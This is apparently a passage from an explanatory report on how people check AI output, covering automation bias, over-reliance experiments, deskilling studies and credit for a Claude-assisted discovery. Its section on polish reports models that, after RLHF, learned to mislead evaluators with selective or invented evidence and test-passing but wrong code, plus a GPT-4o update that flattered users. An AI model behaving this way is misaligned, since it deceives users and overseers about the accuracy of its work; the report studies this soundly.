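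Mestre accepts that he can't show Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists and domain experts. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives Claude more credit, because it received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting.

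Whether Claude was first is a separate question from how capable it is. If Claude found the repeats without help from Mestre's drafts, his earlier work makes the discovery less novel but makes the search better evidence of Claude's ability, since a specialist had independently thought the same system worth years of study. If his material did reach the model, the search is much weaker evidence. The session records can show which agent noticed the repeats, but not what the model had learned in training.

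Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes, supplied five examples and reviewed the agents' reports. Readers could assess this human direction more easily if Anthropic published its exact prompts, which the Irish Times article notes it had not described. To estimate how often such a search succeeds, they would also need to know what happened to the other nineteen candidates.

Anthropic's next biology result raised the same question. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes a search with Claude through 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms vaults, hollow particles in cells whose function is unknown. The team put candidate genes into bacteria and managed to purify the proteins made from 15 of those genes. Seven of the proteins formed vault-like particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered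 vaults and was advising the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes came up with unusable ideas. Someone had to weed those out, by judgement or in the laboratory, and a list of successes doesn't show that work.

### Separating the tool from its user

To measure a tool's error rate, someone has to score its output before the user changes it. The council could save the tool's first drafts and have one of the officer's colleagues check them against the original sources. Comparing those drafts with her finished reports would then show what share of the errors she caught.

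If nobody can identify every error in a set of drafts, two people can estimate the total by checking the drafts separately. Suppose one finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four errors are on both lists. The first checker found four of the second's six errors, which suggests that he catches about two-thirds of all errors. If so, the eight he found are two-thirds of a total of about twelve. Together they found ten, so about two probably remain. This method assumes that the checkers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If some errors look plausible to everyone, the estimate will be too low.

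A log of interventions should record what the person did and why, because people also intervene when nothing is wrong. When a driver takes over from a car's software, engineers could replay the moment in a simulator to see what the software would have done. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for a log. In one trial, experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The log should also count discarded drafts, because otherwise a user who kept one draft out of four might report one success in one attempt.

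Outsiders often have no way to make these checks. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* criticises Tesla for not publishing mileage data that others can audit. The company has also blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of the 3,763 crash reports it has filed with the American road safety regulator. Courts need the same kind of information to divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker.

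The most direct way to test what a tool can do alone is to remove the person. A researcher can run an agent without answering its questions, or score a randomly chosen draft instead of the best one. Removing a car's driver is dangerous outside a simulator or a closed track, and it may not remove all human help. Motorhead reports that remote operators intervened five times in Tesla's robotaxis, which the company presents as able to drive themselves.

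### When users make a tool look worse

Users can also hide a tool's ability. Suppose a user turns a share *f* of the tool's right answers into wrong ones, perhaps because she distrusts it or misremembers a fact. The delivered error rate is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If a tool gets 5% of tasks wrong, and its user corrects half of those errors but makes 10% of the right answers wrong, then 12% of the finished work is wrong, compared with 5% if the user had changed nothing.

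Review reduces errors only if the user corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. This requires *ed* to be larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the share of wrong answers she corrects, and *f* is the share of right answers she spoils. If the tool errs on 20% of tasks and she corrects 90% of the errors, she can spoil up to 22% of the right answers without increasing the total number of errors. If the tool errs on only 1%, she can spoil no more than about 0.9%. A reviewer who reduced errors with an early version of a tool can therefore add errors with a later, more accurate version, even if she is just as careful.

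Poor requests can also make a tool look less capable than it is. A user who leaves out an important detail may get a wrong answer when the tool would have answered correctly with that detail. This may partly explain why members of the public who consulted medical chatbots in a trial did worse than the chatbots did alone. Even a test without a user depends on a request that somebody wrote, so a tool has no single error rate, and a test with expert prompts shows what the tool can do for an expert.

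If a person will always check the tool's output, the combined result of person and tool is the right measure. The committee wants correct bus reports and has no reason to care whether the officer or the software got the figures right. But the people in the test have to resemble the people who will use the tool, and they need the same amount of time for checking. A trial that gives volunteers a whole afternoon for each report is a poor guide to results in an office where staff have ten minutes.

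The council still needs to know the tool's own error rate to decide how much time staff need. If a tool gets 20% of reports wrong and staff catch and correct 90% of those errors, 2% of the final reports are wrong, the same as with an unchecked tool that gets 2% wrong. But staff using the first tool have to read every report and correct eighteen in every hundred.

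## How often do people accept wrong output?

The catch rates in the examples so far were illustrative, but researchers have measured how people respond to wrong output, usually by planting errors in an aid's advice and counting how many people accept them. People often do. In one experiment, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers about four times out of five. Many of them would have got the question wrong without the chatbot, so it did not cause all of those mistakes.

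### What to compare wrong advice with

Suppose an AI system wrongly tells a hundred transport officers that bus passenger numbers fell by 12% last year, and seventy of them report that figure. Another hundred officers work without the system, and fifty of them also report 12%, because an old press release gives that figure. The system's advice then accounts for about twenty of the seventy wrong answers in the first group.

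If a share *w*₁ of people give the wrong answer after wrong advice, and a share *w*₀ give it with no advice, the effect of the wrong advice is

*w*₁ − *w*₀.

The groups with and without advice must otherwise be alike, so researchers usually assign people to them at random.

A count of over-reliance would include all seventy officers, but it would be poor evidence of automation bias, which concerns how people reach an answer. Some of the seventy may have found the press release themselves, seen that it matched the system's figure, and felt reasonably sure. To show bias, a researcher needs some sign that an officer did not look for evidence or did not weigh it, such as a bus company's return left unopened on her desk.

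Many studies compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, which makes wrong advice look more harmful than it is. Suppose 50% of the officers are right without advice, 90% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice. Accuracy is 60 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 20 points lower than with no advice. The other 40 points are the benefit of right advice.

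Researchers can also ask the same person for an answer before and after she sees the advice. For numerical estimates, they often calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far her estimate moved towards the advice divided by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. An officer who guesses 4%, sees advice of 12% and settles on 8% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers can then identify who changed their mind, which they can't do by comparing groups. But people may defend an answer they have already written down, so this method may understate how much they would rely on a system they consulted first.

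### Flight displays and mammograms

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which eighty students worked at a simulated flight display, some with a monitoring aid and some without. The experiment had a proper comparison group for omission errors because both groups faced the same events and had the same gauges. The aid therefore accounts for the extra events that its users missed.

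Commission errors are harder to compare, because students without the aid had no recommendations to follow. The case for bias is that some students followed a bad recommendation instead of acting on the gauges in front of them, which they knew to be accurate. However, the participants were not pilots, and the aid was a simple program that was right most of the time.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the last forty suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

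Inexperienced and very experienced readers did almost equally well when the system's suggestions were right, but the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely to get the answer right when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have missed this difference.

Both drops in accuracy are differences between readers' results with right suggestions and with wrong ones, so they include the lost benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones. If the inexperienced readers would have been right 60% of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points, not 60. The accuracy figures also don't show how many readers took the suggested category, since a reader who rejected it and picked another wrong one was also marked wrong. Still, radiologists working unaided would be right well over a fifth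 of the time, so many of these readers must have followed the suggestion.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. That seems right for the size of the effect, but perhaps too cautious about whether the effect exists.

### Doctors advised by a language model

These older aids signalled an event or suggested a category, whereas a language model gives a doctor a diagnosis with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output.

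Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources, or neither. The researchers gave half the doctors the recommendations unchanged and gave the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six. Three doctors marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points.

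*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the score gives credit for several parts of an answer, so it doesn't show how often doctors accepted an error. Their first-choice diagnoses are more useful here. These were right in 90.5% of cases for doctors who got only error-free recommendations, and in 76.1% for doctors who got flawed ones in three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, doctors put a wrong diagnosis first in about 38% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 9.5% when the recommendation was sound.

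According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT's recommendations, so the share misled was probably higher among those who did than among all participants.

The trial had no group without AI, so here too some of the gap may come from missing the benefit of correct advice. That part may be small. Sánchez cites an earlier randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to doctors' scores. If correct advice helped as little in Pakistan, most of the gap is harm from wrong advice. However, the earlier trial used different doctors and cases, and the Pakistan trial, with 22 doctors in each group, was too small to give a precise figure.

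*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used errors that a model had made by itself. Twenty-eight doctors, from recent trainees to consultant haematologists, each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. For each case, they first read the admission record and gave a diagnosis alone. They answered again after seeing the ten diagnoses that ChatGPT-o1 listed as most likely, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. They could not change earlier answers.

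Overall, less experienced doctors improved with the model's help, but specialists did not improve significantly. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, doctors often failed to improve, and some got worse. Only the doctors who got worse are evidence of harm, since those who were wrong both before and after seeing the list lost only time.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a larger simulation with 223 health professionals that also had an unaided baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this presumably refers to the odds, since the probability can't rise tenfold unless people are nearly always wrong without help. Incorrect support made decisions significantly less accurate than having no AI support.

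### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments that separate the help AI gives from the harm it does. Together with a small extra sample, the experiments cover 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers.

The experiment used puzzles that tempt people into one particular wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each participant answered seven puzzles. A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, with hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. It was wrong about half the time. Participants could consult or ignore it before typing in their final answer.

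In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

People without the chatbot were right 45.8% of the time. People with access to it were right 71.0% of the time when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, counting all puzzles, whether or not they consulted it. Access therefore raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 points when it was wrong.

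The difference was only fourteen points, even though people followed four out of five of the chatbot's wrong answers, partly because they never asked it about nearly half of the puzzles. Another reason is that people without the chatbot already got 54% of the puzzles wrong, in many cases presumably by falling for the same tempting answer.

By a rough calculation, the chatbot added about 27 mistakes for every hundred puzzles on which people consulted it and it gave them a wrong answer. This assumes that people who did not consult it on a puzzle did as well as people who had no chatbot. To bring the overall figure down to 31.5%, those who were given a wrong answer must then have been right only about 19% of the time. They got about 81 of every hundred such puzzles wrong, and would have got about 54 wrong without the chatbot.

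The assumption is reasonable, because in the later experiments, people who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people answering without it. The result also fits Shaw and Nave's combined data from all three experiments. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, people followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the rest of the time.

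Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They counted it whenever someone consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer. This includes both someone who had already reached the same wrong answer, 10 cents, and only wanted confirmation, and someone who copied the answer without reading the question. Participants received wrong answers at random, so the experiments show that those answers did harm. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how many people stopped thinking.

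Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy after it gave a wrong answer was 12.1% with the time limit and 20.4% without it. People also did worse without the chatbot when they had the limit, at 32.6% compared with 46.9%. Accuracy after wrong answers was therefore about 20 points below that baseline with the limit and 26 points below it without. Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles in general, but these figures give no sign that it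 made wrong advice more harmful.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become more selective about which answers they followed.

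The improvement is less clear when measured against the baseline. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on all puzzles, whether or not people consulted the chatbot.

| Participants | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, bonuses and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

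Bonuses and feedback raised accuracy by 15 points when the chatbot gave wrong answers, and by 22 points when people worked without it. Compared with working without the chatbot, access to wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 points in the control group and 19 points in the rewarded group. Each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so both baselines are imprecise and the difference between 12 and 19 may well be chance. But the rewarded participants probably rejected more wrong answers partly because they were solving more of the puzzles themselves, and access to wrong answers still lowered their accuracy considerably.

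The design can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, since the same people got both. This matters in practice because a manager can offer the transport officer a bonus for correct reports, but nobody tells the officer after every sentence whether it was true.

### What users type next

Unlike in studies with planted errors, nobody has marked which answers are wrong in ordinary use, so researchers have to work from what users do. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two large collections, where each exchange was an assistant's answer and the user's next message. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to have them recorded.

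In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if the user carried on. Users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

The 28.7% figure measures how often users questioned answers overall, so it can't be used to work out what share of the wrong answers they caught or accepted. If one answer in ten was wrong, users could have questioned all of the wrong answers or none of them and still have reached 28.7%. Some of their challenges were probably mistaken too.

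Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 70.6% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

The logs contain only messages, so they don't show checking done elsewhere. Say the transport officer reads that passenger numbers fell by 12%, opens the bus company's return in another window, and finds a different figure. If she tells the assistant, her reply counts as a challenge. If she corrects the figure in her own document and asks for the next paragraph, her reply counts as acceptance. So does a reply from an officer who looked up a figure and found it correct. If she closes the chat, the exchange is not in the sample, because Biswas and Lin included only answers that drew a reply.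 The sample therefore omits the last answer in each conversation, which may be the one the user goes on to use.

For these reasons, people probably check more than the logs suggest, but 28.7% could also be an overestimate. People may be more likely to share a conversation publicly if it contains an argument. And asking the assistant whether it is sure is only a weak check, because the answer comes from the same system. In a sample of replies, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the language model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

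Biswas and Lin also looked at what the answers gave users to check. In 31.9% of the answers, the assistant invoked an outside authority, such as research, a report or unnamed experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The 31.9% figure is probably too high, because about a third of the cases in a small audit held up poorly. Adjusting for that would lower it to about 21%. The 1.33% figure may be too low, because the collections don't preserve everything that users saw on screen. In the records from Perplexity, two-fifths of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached, though some sources may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

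Even allowing generously for both problems, assistants referred to evidence far more often than the surviving records show them providing it. An officer who reads "according to official figures" without a link has to find out which figures are meant before she can check them.

### From the experiments to ordinary work

Across the experiments, wrong advice led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, but the results don't provide a percentage that a hospital or council could apply to its own staff.

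One obstacle to applying these rates to other tools is that the aids in these studies were wrong so often. In the mammography study almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the trial in Pakistan and the puzzle experiments about half were. If people follow 80% of a tool's wrong answers, a tool that is wrong half the time leaves them with 40 wrong answers in every hundred, while one that is wrong once in fifty leaves them with fewer than two. The share of wrong answers that people follow may also change with the error rate. Someone who sees an error in one answer out of fifty has fewer chances to become suspicious than someone who sees one in every other answer, and may have stopped checking. Laboratory rates could therefore be too low for a reliable tool.

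The researchers also chose which errors to plant, so their experiments show how people handle the errors they thought of. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, for example, gave the wrong answer that people were most likely to find convincing. In ordinary use, a language model sometimes makes an error that any reader would notice, and sometimes one that no reader could find without the original source.

People in the puzzle experiments also had little to check against. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, so the participants could test an answer only by solving the puzzle themselves. The transport officer can check hers in a minute by opening the bus company's return. Even an easy check may not prevent mistakes, since some of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's students still followed the aid when the correct reading was on the same screen.

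Nobody was hurt by a wrong answer in any of these studies. Radiologists read old or prepared images, the patients in the trial in Pakistan were fictitious, and a puzzle was worth at most 20 cents and a lottery entry. People may take more care with a real patient, but they may also have other patients waiting and less time than the twelve and a half minutes per case that the doctors in Pakistan had. It is unclear whether the extra care or the time pressure matters more, and the answer may differ between wards.

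Participants in the trial in Pakistan and the puzzle experiments decided when to consult the AI. People probably ask for help mostly when they are unsure, and unsure people are more likely to accept what they are told. The 79.8% rate describes people who had chosen to ask. It could be quite different in an office where the software drafts every report and staff see its answer before forming their own view. The comparison across all puzzles doesn't have this problem, because Shaw and Nave assigned access and accuracy at random, but it depends on how often people in that laboratory chose to ask. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

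## Why do errors get past the people who check?

A transport officer may forward a report with a wrong figure because she was distracted, decided the figure wasn't worth five minutes of checking, took the confident prose as a sign that it was right, or didn't know enough about buses to doubt it. Researchers have found some evidence for each explanation, and each implies that different errors will get through.

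### Busy people and reliable aids

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and proposed one model to explain both. In their model, a person with several tasks has to divide limited attention between them. If an aid is usually right, looking at the evidence behind its output seldom tells her anything new, so she looks less often and gives the time to her other tasks. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, which encourages her to look even less often, and she may hardly be looking at all by the time the aid makes a mistake.

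The model fits the conditions under which people become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. The best-known demonstration is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers at a simple flight simulator steered, managed the fuel and monitored an automated system that handled engine faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers had to catch.

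Volunteers caught about a third of the faults that an automated system missed when its reliability stayed the same throughout, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine gauges caught nearly all of them, so the faults weren't too hard to see. Experience offers little protection against complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts as well as beginners.

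The model predicts that people will miss the largest share of errors when errors are rare, when the tool has been steady for a long time and when they are busy. A more reliable tool can still reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose the officer's AI system gets ten reports in a hundred wrong and she catches eight of them, so two wrong reports reach the committee. A better version gets only two in a hundred wrong, but she has relaxed and catches only 30% of the errors, so an average of 1.4 reach the committee. The committee receives 30% fewer wrong reports, even though the tool produces 80% fewer.

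People can also look at contradicting evidence without taking it in. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, volunteers ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some who acted on a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, many pilots who responded to a false warning of an engine fire later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

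The officer may open the bus company's return, look down the column and see what she expects, so a manager can't treat an opened file as proof that someone checked it.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, where a person who is looking elsewhere may never see a fault that appears on a gauge. A wrong figure in a report stays on the page, so the officer can come back to it after answering her email, if she decides to. Divided attention therefore probably explains fewer of her errors than of a pilot's.

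### Deciding that a check isn't worth it

Checking takes time that the officer could spend on something else. If she weighs this sensibly, she will check a statement when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the statement is wrong, *L* is the loss that checking would avoid if it is wrong, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose she needs five minutes to compare a figure with the bus company's return, and the comparison catches every mistake. If a wrong figure reaches the committee, sorting out the consequences takes her five hours, or 300 minutes. If one figure in forty is wrong, each check takes five minutes and saves her an average of 7.5, so she should check. If a new version of the software gets only one figure in a hundred wrong, each check saves an average of three minutes, and she should stop checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of one in sixty.

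She used to spend 5,000 minutes checking every thousand figures, and no wrong figures reached the committee. Now she checks none of them and loses 3,000 minutes to the ten wrong figures that get through. She saves 2,000 minutes overall, so although the committee sees more errors than before, she hasn't been careless or biased.

Some figures may be more likely to be wrong than others. If she knows that passenger numbers rarely change by more than 3% in a year, she might think a 12% fall has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Checking it would then save 60 minutes on average, so she should check it even with the new software. A colleague who knows nothing about buses would treat the 12% like any other figure and skip the check.

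Her policy is reasonable for the council only if the 300 minutes cover the whole loss. If a wrong figure leads the council to cut a route, passengers bear most of the loss. If the officer herself would lose only half an hour, a check saves her an average of just 45 seconds, even at the original error rate of one in forty. The council would want her to check, but she has little reason of her own to do so.

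If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits like this, they should catch more errors when checking is easier and when more depends on the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which covers five studies with 731 people in all. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people who solved the mazes alone in pilot studies.

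In the first study, people who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes than on easy ones. They could check a suggestion only by solving the maze, which took more work when the maze was harder. Other participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where it saved people the most work, but made no detectable difference on the easy and medium ones.

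In the second study, the researchers gave people the path as a list of written directions, such as left, up, right. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw highlighted paths, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The fifteen people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

The researchers then paid 114 people one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other half, always on the hardest mazes. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents. In the last study, people could earn 100 credits, worth just five or ten cents, for working with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for working with its path as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones,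 and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results may explain why several earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation broke the meal down into ingredients. Checking the ingredients took about as much effort as estimating the calories without help.

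The bonus study is the clearest evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, because the bonus changed the reward for a correct answer without changing the mazes. The highlighting results have a second possible explanation. A highlighted path that runs through a wall reduces the effort of checking, but it also makes the error easier to see, so people might have caught more errors even if they had tried equally hard with and without highlighting. Some people who agreed with the AI on a hard maze had probably tried to solve it and failed. Even someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time.

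Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected highlighting to make less difference to people who enjoy demanding thought, since those people would check anyway. They didn't find this on the hardest mazes. An analysis of the medium mazes suggested it, but this is weaker evidence because they hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

The mazes were easier to check than most AI output because the path always showed whether the answer was right. When a language model explains why passenger numbers fell by 12%, the explanation may be as wrong as the figure, so the officer has to check both. Even so, experiments with less clear-cut tasks had similar results. Bonuses and feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and people in the large annotation experiment corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort.

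### Polish as a sign of accuracy

To decide whether a figure is worth checking, the officer needs some idea of how likely it is to be wrong. She seldom knows the tool's error rate, so she goes partly by how the text reads. Psychologists call the ease with which people take something in *fluency*, and it affects what they believe. In an experiment Reber and Schwarz published in 1999, people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background.

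Clear writing used to be a fairly good sign of careful office work, because someone who wrote a clear report had usually spent days with the figures. A language model can produce clear prose as quickly as muddled prose, so the clarity of its prose is weak evidence that anyone looked at the figures. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people were also more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

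The way developers train models may make these cues more misleading. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of the model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If people approve of an answer because it is convincing, the training rewards convincing answers along with correct ones.

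In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, which came with an argument in its favour. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Correct judgements earned more money.

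After training, people approved more of the outputs, although the share of all outputs that were correct barely rose. The table shows how many percentage points approval rose and how often people misjudged an output before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Misjudged before | Misjudged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted approval of an answer and its argument | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
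| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues also looked separately at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first kind of reward, people accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With the second, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points. People also became more confident when they approved wrong outputs.

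Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong about half the time. After the first kind of training, people were wrong more often than that. However, they had only three minutes per passage, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

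Human judges said the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were consistent but used selective or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some of this is a direct result of what the training rewarded. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually tried a program on only two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Many of the resulting programs were partly wrong but still passed the tests that people wrote for them.

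This experiment is better evidence for the effect of appearance than a survey of what users find convincing, because only the outputs changed, while the time limits and pay stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the chatbots people use at work, because the models were small even for 2024 and the training for programming tasks used simple tests as a stand-in for human approval. Someone needs to repeat the experiment with current models and with checkers who have time to read the source.

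Later work supports parts of the explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company blamed this partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported the same year, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models, and methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Both cases suggest that developers can end up with models that are more pleasing or persuasive but less accurate, though neither repeats Wen and colleagues' measurement of how often checkers catch errors.

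If errors get through because they look right, paying people more or giving them extra time will help only if they use the time to look at outside evidence. The officer could read the paragraph about the 12% fall five times and find it more convincing each time.

### Not knowing enough to notice

Checkers can also miss errors because they lack the skill to spot them. This may be why the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did so badly when the suggestion was wrong. A bonus would not have given them that skill. This could be a common problem with chatbots, because people often ask for help with subjects they know little about.

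People who have the skill may also lose it. Bainbridge feared this would happen to operators who seldom had to take over from automation. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during the exam.

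The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It counted only colonoscopies that they did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand.

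The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. When the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations, the doctors were still less likely to find an adenoma after the change. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the mix of patients, the time of year or some other trend could account for part of the drop.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively without it. That would be a problem of attention, and it might go away after a few weeks without the software. The study measured how many patients doctors found growths in when working without AI, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught while using it.

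*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from Anthropic, tested whether people who use AI acquire a skill in the first place. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use Trio, a software library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the code. That group finished the work about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. On a quiz that everyone then took without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group.

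The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code), the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI system's work. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things tended to score higher than people who had it write everything. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

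The quiz came only minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the gap lasts or would affect people's work a year later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such studies should test people without AI, after a delay, and on tasks that require applying what they learned to something new. It also describes a weaker comparison, in which students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the difference in scores doesn't establish that AI kept students from learning.

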